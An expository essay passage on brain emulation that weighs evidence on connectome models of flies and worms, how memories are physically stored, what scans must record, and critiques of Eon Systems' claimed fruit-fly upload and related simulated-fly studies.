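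In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), Mineault points out that fly brains are highly stereotyped, meaning the same types of neuron connect in similar patterns from one fly to the next. Much of what the fly's brain does is therefore built into its wiring, while the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. For example, the fly's sense of direction relies on a physical ring of neurons, whose connections shift a patch of activity around the ring as the fly turns.

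Stereotyped wiring makes modelling easier because a modeller can measure a cell type in one fly and use the result for every fly. The fly's visual system also repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times across the field of view, so Lappalainen and colleagues assembled that circuit from two datasets and copied it across 721 columns. Human cortex has no circuit that repeats this exactly.

Shiu and colleagues built their model from the wiring of one fly's brain and tested its predictions on other flies. This works because the pathways for feeding and grooming are much the same in all of them, but it means the tests don't show whether the model captured anything specific to the scanned fly. If that fly had learned to avoid a certain smell, testing the 164 predictions would not have shown whether the model avoided it too. The result is closer to a model of the species than to an upload, even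 when engineers connect such models to virtual bodies.

The behaviours in these studies are also favourable cases, because feeding, grooming and detecting motion are fast responses with known inputs and outputs, and natural selection has had a long time to make them reliable. A circuit that has to work in every fly, despite differences in temperature and in how each brain developed, is unlikely to be near a point where small changes would greatly alter what it does. Circuits that hold a signal for several seconds, or store what one animal has learned, might be much more sensitive.

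But stereotyped wiring can't be the whole explanation, because the worm's wiring is also very similar from one animal to the next, and models based on it did badly. The results probably differ partly because the tests did. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons, while Shiu and colleagues mostly checked whether particular neurons took part in a pathway. The fly model might also do badly if someone stimulated neurons throughout a living fly's brain and compared every response, and the worm's wiring might look better if researchers judged it only on a few strong reflexes. Until researchers run the same test on both animals, it is hard to say how much of the difference is biological.

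### Data that could settle the question

The most useful data would come from recording an animal's brain activity and then scanning the same brain, because differences between individuals could not then explain a mismatch between the wiring and the activity.

Such data are starting to appear. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report that their team at Google has released a preliminary version of the Fish Fire&Wire dataset, which combines whole-brain activity and structure for the same larval zebrafish. The team and researchers at Harvard are due to publish a separate dataset that adds the molecular types of cells to a map of a whole zebrafish brain. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes the MICrONS dataset, which links activity and wiring for nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons in the mouse visual cortex.

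With a dataset like the fish's, researchers could build a model from the wiring, fit its unknown parameters to recordings from a few hundred neurons, and then predict the activity of the tens of thousands left out. If Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result applies to real brains, the predictions should improve quickly as researchers add the first recordings. If the predictions stay poor however many recordings they use, as happened when Randi and colleagues fitted the worm's connections, the model is probably missing a mechanism and not just parameter values.

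Researchers should run the same procedure on a scrambled connectome, because a flexible model might fit the recordings well with almost any wiring. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) describes suitable controls for the fly visual model. One is a random network with the same number of neurons and connections. A stricter control also keeps the number of connections each neuron has and changes only which neurons they join. If the real wiring predicts activity no better than the stricter control, the precise connections contribute little to the prediction.

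Recordings of undisturbed activity would still leave some settings undetermined, as they did for the two pairs of neurons that differed only under the drug. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, and to judge models partly by how they respond to controlled disturbances. In the fish, researchers would stimulate or silence chosen neurons before the scan, then check whether the model responds as that fish did.

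Maps of several individuals can show how much wiring varies between them. Januszewski and Jain's team has also helped map the complete nervous system of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons, and researchers can now compare it with maps of females in the regions that both sexes share. A more direct test for uploading would be to train two similar animals to do opposite things, scan both, and see whether someone with only the scans could tell which was which.

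## What else must be recorded: memory, chemistry and slow changes

Scans of two animals' brains could show what each had learned only if they recorded the physical change that learning made. Neuroscientists call this change an engram, a word the German zoologist Richard Semon introduced more than a century ago. They still disagree about what it consists of, and so about what a scan of preserved tissue must record before anyone could recover a person's memories and habits from it.

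### Memory in a silent brain

A preserved brain has no electrical activity, so a scan of it could not contain a person's long-term memories if ongoing activity held them. Evidence from surgery on the aorta, the body's main artery, suggests that it does not. In a procedure called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool the patient and then stop the circulation. If the brain gets cold enough, electrodes on the scalp no longer detect any electrical activity.

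Stecker, Cheung and colleagues monitored 109 of these patients in *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (2001) and found that detectable electrical activity in their brains stopped at 17.8 °C on average. The temperature varied widely between patients, and *A Systematic Review of How Cardiopulmonary Bypass Parameters Influence Electroencephalogram Signals* (2026) gives a range from 7.2 to 23.1 °C.

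In *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs* (2009), Percy, Widman and colleagues sent questionnaires to 45 people with mentally demanding jobs whose surgeons had cooled them and stopped their circulation, for 27 minutes on average. The 29 who replied rated themselves 3.01 on average, on a scale where 3 meant "not much change" since before the operation and 1 meant much worse. People who knew them well, usually their spouses, rated them 3.00. Patients who had aortic surgery without circulatory arrest scored almost the same, and the scores for memory alone were also close to 3.

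A questionnaire could easily miss the loss of a few scattered memories, and patients who had done badly may have been less likely to reply. But if long-term memory depended on uninterrupted activity, these patients would have woken with almost no long-term memories, and their spouses would have noticed.

The brain's electrical activity may not stop completely. In *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Ross, Jan and colleagues, 2025), three of the nine patients with usable recordings showed slow brain waves while their circulation was stopped. Scalp electrodes would also miss a few scattered neurons firing. Still, it is hard to see how such sparse activity could preserve a lifetime of memories through the cooling and rewarming.

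Experiments with drugs also suggest that old memories are stable. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, report that temporarily stopping an animal's cells from making proteins disrupts a new memory but does not affect recall of what the animal learned six or more days earlier.

Cold stops neurons from firing but leaves most of their molecules in place. The surgical evidence therefore shows that memory depends on something lasting, which a scan could in principle record, but it fits equally well with memories stored in synapses, in chemical changes to proteins or in marks on DNA.

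Cold can remove structures that a scan would look for. Most excitatory synapses sit on dendritic spines, tiny bulbs on a neuron's dendrites. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues describe an experiment in which spines disappeared from neurons of the hippocampus, a region needed for forming many kinds of memory, when the tissue cooled. The spines came back in the same places on rewarming, so something other than the spines must have preserved their locations. A scan of a brain that cooled before preservation might miss synapses that the living brain would have restored.

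### Reading a synapse's strength from its size

If the brain stores memories in the strengths of its synapses, a scan has to reveal those strengths. An electron microscope shows a synapse's size, which may be a good guide to its strength. In the hippocampus, the volume of a spine's head varies about 180-fold, according to *Illuminating Relationships Between the Pre- and Post-synapse*. Larger spines generally have more working receptors for glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter in mammals. *Bidirectional in vivo structural dendritic spine plasticity revealed by two-photon glutamate uncaging* describes this correlation as tight, both in slices of young hippocampus and in the cortex of living adult mice.

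In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues estimated how precisely the brain sets a synapse's size by comparing pairs of synapses that one axon makes on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals on each side, so they should be the same size if that history determines it. In a scan of rat hippocampus, the spine heads in such pairs were nearly identical in size. Bartol and colleagues estimated that synapses there come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, so each can store about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (2023) used a different method on several brain areas and species and found 4 to 10 distinguishable sizes.

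These figures give the information in a synapse's size, which is useful for copying a brain only if size predicts strength. Rais and Wiegert (2026), in *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*, tested this in awake mice. They used light to make neurons fire on one side of the hippocampus and measured how much calcium entered spines on the other side. Across the 175 spines that responded, larger spines tended to respond more, but the correlation was 0.27, so volume accounted for only about 7% of the differences in response.

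The true relationship is probably closer than that, because calcium indicates strength only indirectly and errors in measuring volume also weaken the correlation. However, *Super-resolution 2-photon microscopy reveals that the morphology of each dendritic spine correlates* (2014) used a sharper microscope and found that a spine's shape was related to how easily molecules diffuse in and out of it, but not to its synaptic properties.

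The arrangement of proteins inside a spine also matters. *Nano-organization of synapses defines synaptic release properties at cortical neuron dendritic spines* (Jafri, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) compared spines containing one cluster of PSD-95, a protein that helps hold receptors in place, with spines containing two. The smallest responses were the same size in both, but the largest responses were more common in spines with two clusters. They were 2.2 times as common when measured by calcium and 25 times as common when measured by glutamate, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The experiment covered only spontaneous signals, not those that spikes cause.

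A weak link between size and strength may still be enough, because memories probably involve many synapses at once. Suppose that learning strengthens $n$ synapses by an average of $d$ standard deviations, and that the correlation between size and strength is $r$. Those synapses will be larger than others by $rd$ standard deviations on average. The average size of $n$ synapses varies by chance by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio of signal to noise is

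$$\frac{rd}{1/\sqrt{n}} = r\,d\,\sqrt{n}$$

If $r$ is 0.27 and $d$ is 1, the ratio is 0.27 for a single synapse, 2.7 for 100 synapses and 8.5 for 1,000. Size therefore gives very little information about any one synapse but could reveal a change across hundreds of them. Because a neuron adds up its inputs, an emulation would get some of the benefit of combining synapses even if nobody knew which ones belong to which memory. *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity* (2023) studies how to recover stored patterns from the connections of a simplified network, and also treats the mismatch between size and strength as noise.

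Averaging only removes errors that are independent of each other. If all the synapses from one type of neuron are stronger than their size suggests, the copy will make them all too weak. Researchers would have to measure the strength of that type of synapse in living tissue and adjust the copy to match.

Rais and Wiegert also found that individual synapses responded inconsistently over time. They tested the same spines every four days for 16 days, and 82% of those that ever responded did so in only one session. Part of this is due to chance, because these synapses often fail to release any transmitter. Yet the share of spines that responded on each dendrite stayed about the same. If a dendrite's total input lasts while its individual synapses change, a copy may not need each synapse's exact strength on the day of the scan.

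### What a wiring scan leaves out

Experience can also change a neuron's excitability, or how readily it fires. In 1996, Moyer, Thompson and Disterhoft reported on rabbits that had learned to expect a puff of air in the eye shortly after a tone. Neurons from the hippocampus of these rabbits fired more readily than neurons from untrained ones. The effect was strongest about a day after training and disappeared within a week, but the rabbits still remembered what they had learned. The change therefore seems to have helped form the memory but not to have stored it. Other brain regions may differ, but a copy would still need roughly the right excitability, because the effect of every synapse depends on it.

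A standard scan doesn't show receptors, just as it doesn't show the ion channels that set excitability, and some synapses lack the receptors they need to pass on a signal. In 1995, two teams found synapses in the hippocampus that had NMDA receptors but no working AMPA receptors. Both types respond to glutamate, but magnesium blocks the NMDA type while the receiving neuron is at rest. These "silent" synapses therefore do nothing on their own until the neuron adds AMPA receptors, which can happen during learning. A modeller who gave every synapse a strength above zero would connect neurons that don't yet affect each other.

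Some silent synapses can be recognized by their shape. In 2022, Vardalaki, Chung and Harnett reported that about 30% of the protrusions on certain neurons in the adult mouse's visual cortex were filopodia, which are thin and have no bulb at the end. The synapses on them lacked AMPA receptors. This is encouraging for scanning, because researchers can learn such a rule from labelled tissue and then apply it to unlabelled images.

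Neuromodulators are a different problem, because they can make one set of connections produce several patterns of activity. The lobster's stomach has circuits that normally produce separate rhythms. In 1990, Dickinson, Mecsas and Marder applied a neuropeptide that merged two of these circuits into one, with a new joint rhythm, without changing the wiring. A copy would need to include which cells have receptors for the peptide, what the peptide does to them, and how much of it is present.

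Of these, the levels of hormones and neuromodulators are probably the easiest to omit. They rise and fall all day without erasing anyone's memories, so a copy could start from typical levels. The receptors are harder to omit. Zanichelli and colleagues report that in *C. elegans*, researchers have identified 461 pairings of a neuropeptide with a receptor that it activates. Some peptides act on several receptors, and some receptors respond to several peptides. Byrnes has doubts about building a copy from its parts because of facts like these.

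Support cells, or glia, may also take part in memory. In 2024, Williamson and colleagues marked the astrocytes, a kind of glial cell, that became active while mice learned to fear a place. When they later reactivated those astrocytes somewhere harmless, the mice froze as if afraid. The astrocytes could trigger the memory, but they may have done so by exciting neighbouring neurons that stored it. A good scan already records the shapes and positions of glia, but not their chemistry.

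Finally, cells can attach small chemical groups to their DNA, which changes how much they use particular genes without changing the genes themselves. *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories* (2016) considers these epigenetic marks, alongside changes to synapses, as possible reasons why some memories last. In 2010, Miller, Sweatt and colleagues blocked the enzymes that attach one kind of mark in part of the cortex of rats. The rats had learned to fear something a month earlier, and the treatment impaired that memory. The marks might hold part of the memory's content, or they might only keep the cell making the proteins its synapses need. In the second case, a copy could leave out the marks and hold the synaptic strengths steady by other means.

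### Could a memory be stored inside a cell?

The mainstream view of memory builds on the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a memory is a group of neurons whose connections grew stronger because the neurons were active together. *What is memory?* (Poo, 2016) gives this as the starting point for modern work on how cells store memories. Since 2012, experimenters have marked the neurons that were active while a mouse learned something and later made the mouse recall it by stimulating those neurons with light. Others have erased memories, created false ones and linked separate ones. These experiments are strong evidence about which neurons a memory involves, but most don't show whether the memory is stored in the connections between the neurons or inside the neurons themselves.

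Randy Gallistel, a psychologist at Rutgers University, argues that memories are stored inside neurons rather than in the synapses between them. Animals remember quantities, such as how long to wait or how far they have walked, and use them in calculations. An ant that has wandered in search of food can head straight home, which requires adding up the distances and directions of its outward journey. Many experiences alter the same synapses, so Gallistel doubts that the brain could read a particular number back from them. He suggests that molecules inside the neuron, perhaps RNA, store numbers much as a computer's memory does.

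The best evidence for this comes from Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps time movements. In 2014, Johansson, Hesslow and colleagues directly stimulated the fibres that carry input to these cells in ferrets, then gave a second signal after a fixed delay of a fraction of a second. The cells learned to pause their firing at a time that matched the delay. The stimulation was uniform, so it is hard to see how the pattern of inputs could have set the timing of the pause, and the cell itself seems to have stored the delay.

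David Glanzman, a neuroscientist at UCLA, reached a similar view by studying the sea slug *Aplysia*. In a 2014 study, his team trained slug neurons in a dish, which made them grow new connections, and then used a treatment that erases memory. The number of connections returned to its earlier level, but those that remained were a mixture of old and new. In whole slugs, a memory that seemed lost came back after a short reminder, which suggests that the memory did not depend on particular connections. In 2018, the team gave slugs electric shocks, which made them withdraw for longer when touched. When the team injected RNA from these slugs into untrained ones, the untrained slugs also withdrew for longer.

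Defenders of the mainstream view can reply that this kind of memory has very little content. A shocked slug becomes jumpier in general, and RNA could produce that by making its sensory neurons fire more readily. Glanzman's team did see this change when they added the RNA to neurons in a dish. The case for memory in RNA would be much stronger if RNA could transfer something specific, such as a fear of one smell but not another. The Purkinje cell result is harder to dismiss, but a delay of a fraction of a second is much simpler than the memory of a wedding. Whatever a cell stores must also reach other cells to affect behaviour, so the connections would still matter.

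In their 2019 review, *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman agree that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive proof is still missing.

If Gallistel is right, a scan that recorded every synapse perfectly would still miss much of what a person knows. That wouldn't make copying impossible, since RNA is also a physical structure. But researchers would have to read the relevant molecules in every neuron, and nobody yet knows which molecules those are or how to interpret them.

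### What neuroscientists expect

In 2016, a group of prominent researchers wrote that there was "a clear consensus" that memories are stored in particular groups of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues checked this with a survey between August and October 2024. They invited people who had published research on engrams, 33 of whom took part, and people listed in the programmes of COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference, 279 of whom took part.

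| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, not of molecular or subcellular details? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could someone in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain that included its molecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| Would an ideally preserved brain hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | median probability 41% |
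| Could an emulation with the animal's long-term memories in theory come from a structural map of its brain, plus recordings from other members of the species? | median probability 40% |
| Could it come from such a map plus recordings of that animal's own brain cells? | median probability 62% |

The 40% figure assumes that researchers already know how each type of cell behaves, because the scenario in the question included detailed recordings of every type from other animals. Someone who gave a low probability therefore doubted that a preserved brain's structure contains everything specific to the individual. The rise to 62% suggests that many respondents thought recordings of the living animal would supply some of what was missing.

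Answers on whether anyone could decode memories from a preserved brain clustered around 10% and around 75%, a split that the medians don't show. The engram researchers' median was lower than the conference group's (30% against 50%), but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance. Respondents also disagreed about the level of detail needed. Most thought memories are stored mainly in the connections between neurons, but most also thought that reading out a memory would require the types and positions of at least some individual molecules. They may have thought of the molecules as a way to measure the connections.

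Only 12% of the engram researchers and 7% of the conference group responded, and some called their own answers wild speculation. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so interest in brain preservation probably didn't affect who took part. The survey is good evidence that the question is open but only weak evidence about the answer. The median respondent expected an even chance of an emulated worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125.

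### Stored values and the rules that change them

A copy needs the strength of each synapse and the plasticity rules that change that strength. Without those rules, it would keep its old memories but could not form new ones, even if every synapse were copied perfectly.

A copy in which only the neurons' activity could change would have memory problems like those of Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus in an operation for epilepsy in 1953. He remembered much of his earlier life and could hold a conversation, but forgot it within minutes. He could still learn skills, such as tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, because other parts of his brain could change. The copy could not learn even these skills, and it could remember a new fact only for as long as its neurons kept firing.

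The wrong rules could be worse than none, because they could destroy the old memories too. In a common model, a synapse strengthens if the sending cell fires first and weakens if it fires second. If $\Delta t$ is the time from the sending cell's spike to the receiving cell's, the change, as a fraction of the synapse's current strength, is

$$\Delta w = A_+ e^{-\Delta t/\tau} \;\; (\Delta t > 0), \qquad \Delta w = -A_- e^{-|\Delta t|/\tau} \;\; (\Delta t < 0)$$

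$A_+$ and $A_-$ are the largest possible changes from one pair of spikes, and $\tau$ sets how close together the spikes must be. If the two cells fire at random, at rates $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, the average strength $\bar{w}$ changes as follows:

$$\frac{d\bar{w}}{dt} = \nu_1 \nu_2\, \tau\, (A_+ - A_-)\, \bar{w}$$

Suppose both cells fire once a second, $\tau$ is 20 milliseconds, and $A_+$ and $A_-$ are both 1% in the original brain. Strengthening and weakening then cancel out on average. The table gives the effect of an error in the copy's value of $A_-$.

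| $A_-$ in the copy | Average strength after one day |
|---|---|
| 1.00% (correct) | 100% |
| 1.01% | 84% |
| 1.05% | 42% |
| 0.95% | 237% |

A copy with a 5% error in one number would lose more than half its average synaptic strength in a day. Real synapses can't be this fragile, and even with the correct value, chance pairings of spikes would make the strengths of individual synapses wander, so the brain must have other mechanisms that hold them steady. A copy would need those mechanisms too, and they might make it more tolerant of errors like the ones in the table.

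Two synapses of the same strength can also differ in how easily they change, depending on their recent history. Neuroscientists call this metaplasticity. If a scan recorded only strength, the two synapses would be identical in the copy, and at least one would respond differently from its original the next time the copy tried to learn something.

Plasticity rules probably depend mostly on the type of synapse, so researchers could work them out in laboratory animals or living samples of human tissue and then apply them to every synapse of that type. They would then need to measure only each synapse's current strength, and perhaps its readiness to change, in the brain being copied. But the experiments would have to last long enough to detect slow effects, such as the hours-long chemical changes that let an animal connect a new taste with a later illness.

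### Labelling molecules alongside the wiring

The preservation method in the survey, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, fixes the brain with chemicals and then stores it at a very low temperature. According to Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, researchers have shown that it preserves the connectome and expect it to keep proteins, fats, RNA and DNA in place. It loses the voltages and the differences in ion concentration across cell membranes. If the evidence from surgery is right, long-term memory doesn't depend on either, and a modeller could start the copy with typical values for both.

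A scan can miss molecules that preservation has kept in place. Davy Deng, in the McGovern Institute's collection of opinions, wants maps of the worm's wiring to include the chemical signature of every connection, together with recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Electron microscopy can't record this chemistry, so researchers are turning to expansion microscopy, which can record some of it.

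Current methods can label about 20 proteins in the same piece of expanded tissue, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Some versions can resolve details of about 20 nanometres, fine enough to trace the dense wiring of mouse cortex while keeping the protein labels. Nobody has combined all this across a whole mouse brain. Faster systems have imaged entire mouse brains, but at lower resolution, and labelling that much tissue would require improvements of several orders of magnitude. Even the worm is difficult, because its tough outer skin keeps the labels out.

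Twenty labels could cover the main receptors for glutamate and GABA, several ion channels and some markers of cell type, but not neuromodulation. The worm alone has around 150 receptors for neuropeptides. Labelling those would take about eight rounds of 20 labels, and the peptides themselves would need more.

Researchers could avoid much of this work by using a few labels to identify each neuron's type and looking up the rest in a catalogue. In the worm, they can already identify almost every neuron in a living animal with a set of coloured markers called NeuroPAL. But a catalogue lists only what is normal for each cell type. Researchers would still have to measure anything changed by an animal's experience, such as the number of AMPA receptors at a particular synapse, in that animal's own tissue.

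Nobody knows how few labels would be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues propose recording the synapses of neurons in a living mouse, then using expansion microscopy to map the receptors in the same neurons. Researchers could then see which labels they need, in addition to a synapse's size, to predict how it behaved in the living mouse.

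## Does lifelike behaviour show that a copy is faithful?

No scan yet records all the chemistry that a copied brain might need, so people tend to judge copies by what they do. In March 2026, a company released a video of a virtual fruit fly walking, grooming itself and eating, and announced that it had uploaded an animal. Critics replied that a program with no simulated brain could have produced much the same video.

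### The fly that Eon Systems announced

Eon Systems is a San Francisco company that wants to emulate brains. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly in a sandy arena, next to a cloud of flickering dots in the shape of a fly's brain. The fly follows invisible taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean off dust, then walks on and eats. On 8 March, the company's chief executive called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026).

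Two days later the company explained how it worked. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a system assembled from parts that other researchers had already published. The brain is the model of identical spiking neurons by Shiu and colleagues, whose lead author is now Eon's head of engineering. The body is NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints, whose shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real one. The brain and body take turns in a loop:

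1. An event in the virtual world activates chosen sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs or mouthparts activates taste neurons, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates its response over 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into simple commands.
4. Controllers in the virtual body carry out the commands for 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

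Most of the output neurons are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord.

| Neurons read | Command |
|---|---|
| oDN1 | walk forwards |
| DNa01 and DNa02 | turn |
| Descending neurons for the antennae, such as aDN1 | groom |
| MN9, a motor neuron | feed |

The body's controllers, not the simulated brain, work out how to move the legs. They had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so activity in oDN1 only has to trigger forward walking. Eon compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let an observer predict where the car will go without simulating the engine.

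The technical post describes the system's limits. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon uses only a handful. Its staff chose by hand how strongly each event should activate the senses and how much each output neuron should affect the body. The model largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning. A second model, of the fly's visual system, feeds activity into the brain, but Eon calls this "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. Eon also says that exchanging signals every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. A fruit fly beats its wings about 200 times a second, so three beats would pass between exchanges.

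### Where the 91% came from

Andregg's announcement doesn't explain how anyone measured "91% behavior accuracy", and the technical post doesn't mention the figure. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, pointed out the omission in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). He wanted the company to compare the virtual fly's behaviour with real data on clearly defined measures.

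The number almost certainly comes from the 2024 study by Shiu and colleagues, which Andregg cites as the source of the neuron model. It is the share of the study's predictions that agreed with experiments on flies. Most of those predictions were about which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. The brain model had no body at the time, so the figure can't measure how well the virtual fly walks, searches for food or switches between activities.

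Andregg also wrote that the fly needed only four things: the connections, their strengths taken from synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite or inhibit others, and the simple neuron model. That list is accurate for the 2024 predictions, but the fly in the video also needed trained controllers to move its body and staff to connect those controllers to the brain.

### The critics and Eon's replies

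Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, who led the survey of neuroscientists on memory, makes the main objection in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026). The body can already walk and groom, so almost any signal that triggers the right controller at the right time will produce flylike behaviour. He suggests that the video would look much the same if a three-line script replaced the brain: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forwards. The makers of NeuroMechFly had already published a video of similar behaviour produced without a connectome.

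The Carboncopies Foundation adds that the body can hide errors in the brain model. If the model sends a noisy or badly timed signal, the controllers still turn it into a normal step. The arena may also be so simple that the fly never has to choose between sensible actions. The glowing activity that viewers saw beside the fly came from the visual model, which barely affected the fly's movements.

Srinivas Turaga, who helped build that visual model, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* (2026) that any random network connected to the virtual body in this way might produce a walking fly.

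That may be true of walking, but it is probably not true of feeding. Shuffling the brain model's connection weights almost always stopped the sugar-sensing neurons from activating MN9. If Eon had used a shuffled brain and changed nothing else, the fly would probably have walked up to the banana and failed to eat it. The real wiring therefore contributes to feeding. But Zeleznikow-Johnston's objection still stands, because a fly controlled by his script would also feed at the right moment, and a viewer couldn't tell the two flies apart.

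When The Verge put the experts' criticisms to Andregg, he stood by the word "upload". He accepted that the fly was not a perfect replica, but said that uploading comes in levels and compared the fly to a "minimum viable product", the first basic version that a start-up releases. He also said he and his colleagues think the fly is conscious in a limited sense. Shiu was more cautious, telling The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

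Zeleznikow-Johnston replies that if using real wiring makes a model a partial upload, then the 2024 brain model was one before Eon gave it a body, and so is any other model that includes anatomical connections. Andregg is right that copies can be more or less accurate, but accuracy here means how well a copy matches a particular original, and this fly has no single original. Its brain wiring comes from one fly and its body from a scan of another, while its visual model repeats a circuit template across the eye.

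### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington group released a simulated fly that walked with the brain of a worm. Brunton, Abe, Hu and Tuthill describe it in *The digital sphinx* (2026), named after the mythical creature with a human head and a lion's body.

The sphinx has three parts. An encoder turns sensory signals from a virtual fly's body into inputs for the worm's neurons. A network with the wiring of all 302 *C. elegans* neurons responds to those inputs. A decoder then turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The encoder and decoder are artificial neural networks, which the team trained by deep reinforcement learning. A program tried out movements, scored how closely they matched those of a walking fly, and adjusted the weights of both networks to raise the score. The team kept the worm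 network's settings fixed throughout.

After training, the body walked like a fly. A worm has no legs, so its nervous system can't contain instructions for walking on six legs. The training must have put most of the skill into the encoder and decoder.

A simplified example shows how little the brain in the middle needs to supply. Walking flies usually move three legs together and then the other three. Suppose that one worm neuron's activity rises and falls as $\sin\omega t$. A decoder can drive leg $k$ with the signal

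$$d_k(t) = w_k \sin\omega t$$

where $w_k$ is +1 for three of the legs and −1 for the others. The two sets of legs now alternate, although the worm neuron has provided nothing except a rhythm. Brunton and colleagues think that a randomly connected network could play the worm brain's part equally well.

The journal eLife published the study with three reviews. The reviewers welcomed it as a warning, and one called it a "clear and memorable existence proof" that a model can match a system's outputs without emulating what happens inside it. But Brunton and colleagues never tested the random network, and the first reviewer asked them to try it, along with a shuffled worm connectome and some simpler source of changing signals. The same reviewer noted that reproducing a short stretch of behaviour may not be hard.

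The other two reviewers pointed out that walking may be an unusually easy case. Worms crawl by sending rhythmic waves along their bodies, so their wiring may be good at producing the rhythm that walking needs. It might be much harder to make a worm's brain navigate by sight or track which way the fly is facing.

The sphinx isn't a reconstruction of Eon's fly either. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to connect the brain and body, but Eon Systems says its staff set those links by hand and only the body's controllers had been trained. If Eon is right, a worm's brain would probably not work in its system, because nothing there could learn to interpret the worm's signals. In both projects, a trained component outside the brain model produces the leg movements, so the fly's walking is very weak evidence about the brain model.

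### What happens when the wiring is wrong

Researchers at Tsinghua University have run the kind of control that the sphinx lacked, on a different simulated fly. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, built a controller called FlyGM from the wiring of an adult fly's brain. Each neuron's state is a list of 32 numbers instead of a voltage. The network updates the states as follows:

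$$M = WH, \qquad H'_v = f(M_v, \eta_v)$$

$H$ holds the current states of all the neurons, and $W$ holds the number of synapses between each pair, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. $M_v$ is therefore the total input to neuron $v$, and $H'_v$ is that neuron's next state. The function $f$ is a small trained network that all the neurons share, and $\eta_v$ is a set of numbers learned for each neuron. As in the sphinx, a trained encoder supplies the inputs and a trained decoder moves the body.

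FlyGM first learned to imitate an ordinary neural network that could already make the virtual fly walk, then improved through reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues trained several other networks the same way. One was a rewired brain in which each neuron kept the same number of incoming and outgoing connections but had different partners. Another had the same number of neurons and connections, but was wired entirely at random. A third was an ordinary layered network. The table gives the average error in the fly's heading, in degrees, while it walked at 3 centimetres a second.

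| Network | Straight | Moderate turn | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Real wiring, all connections equal | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Rewired brain | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random connections | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary layered network | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The real wiring did best in every condition. But the control networks had equal connection strengths, so the second row is the fairer comparison with the rewired brain. This comparison roughly halves the real wiring's advantage on sharp turns, from 5.3 degrees to 2.6.

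The rewired brain's results matter more for judging copies. Nearly all its connections were wrong, yet it still walked, and its error on a straight path was only about two degrees larger than the real wiring's, a difference nobody would notice in a video. Careful measurement did reveal the difference, and the sharp turns exposed the random network completely. Behaviour can therefore reveal wrong wiring if the task is hard enough and someone measures the result.

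Even the best row in the table doesn't show that FlyGM works like a fly. FlyGM treats glutamate as excitatory, whereas the brain model in Eon's fly treats it as inhibitory. The two models can't both be right about most of the neurons that use glutamate, but FlyGM walks well anyway, presumably because training adjusted everything else to suit. FlyGM also includes only the brain, so its decoder has to replace the nerve cord.

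### The male fly connectome and the games

That nerve cord contains about 15,000 neurons, and Eon's fly lacks them too. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. The neurons that control a body part mostly get their strongest connections from sensory neurons in the same part, and weaker long-range connections link these local loops. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who worked on the map, thinks the loops probably drive most actions and the brain's cognitive regions act more like supervisors. This picture comes from simulating how signals would spread through the wiring, so experiments still have to confirm it. If it is right, a model that skips the nerve cord replaces much of what produces a fly's behaviour.

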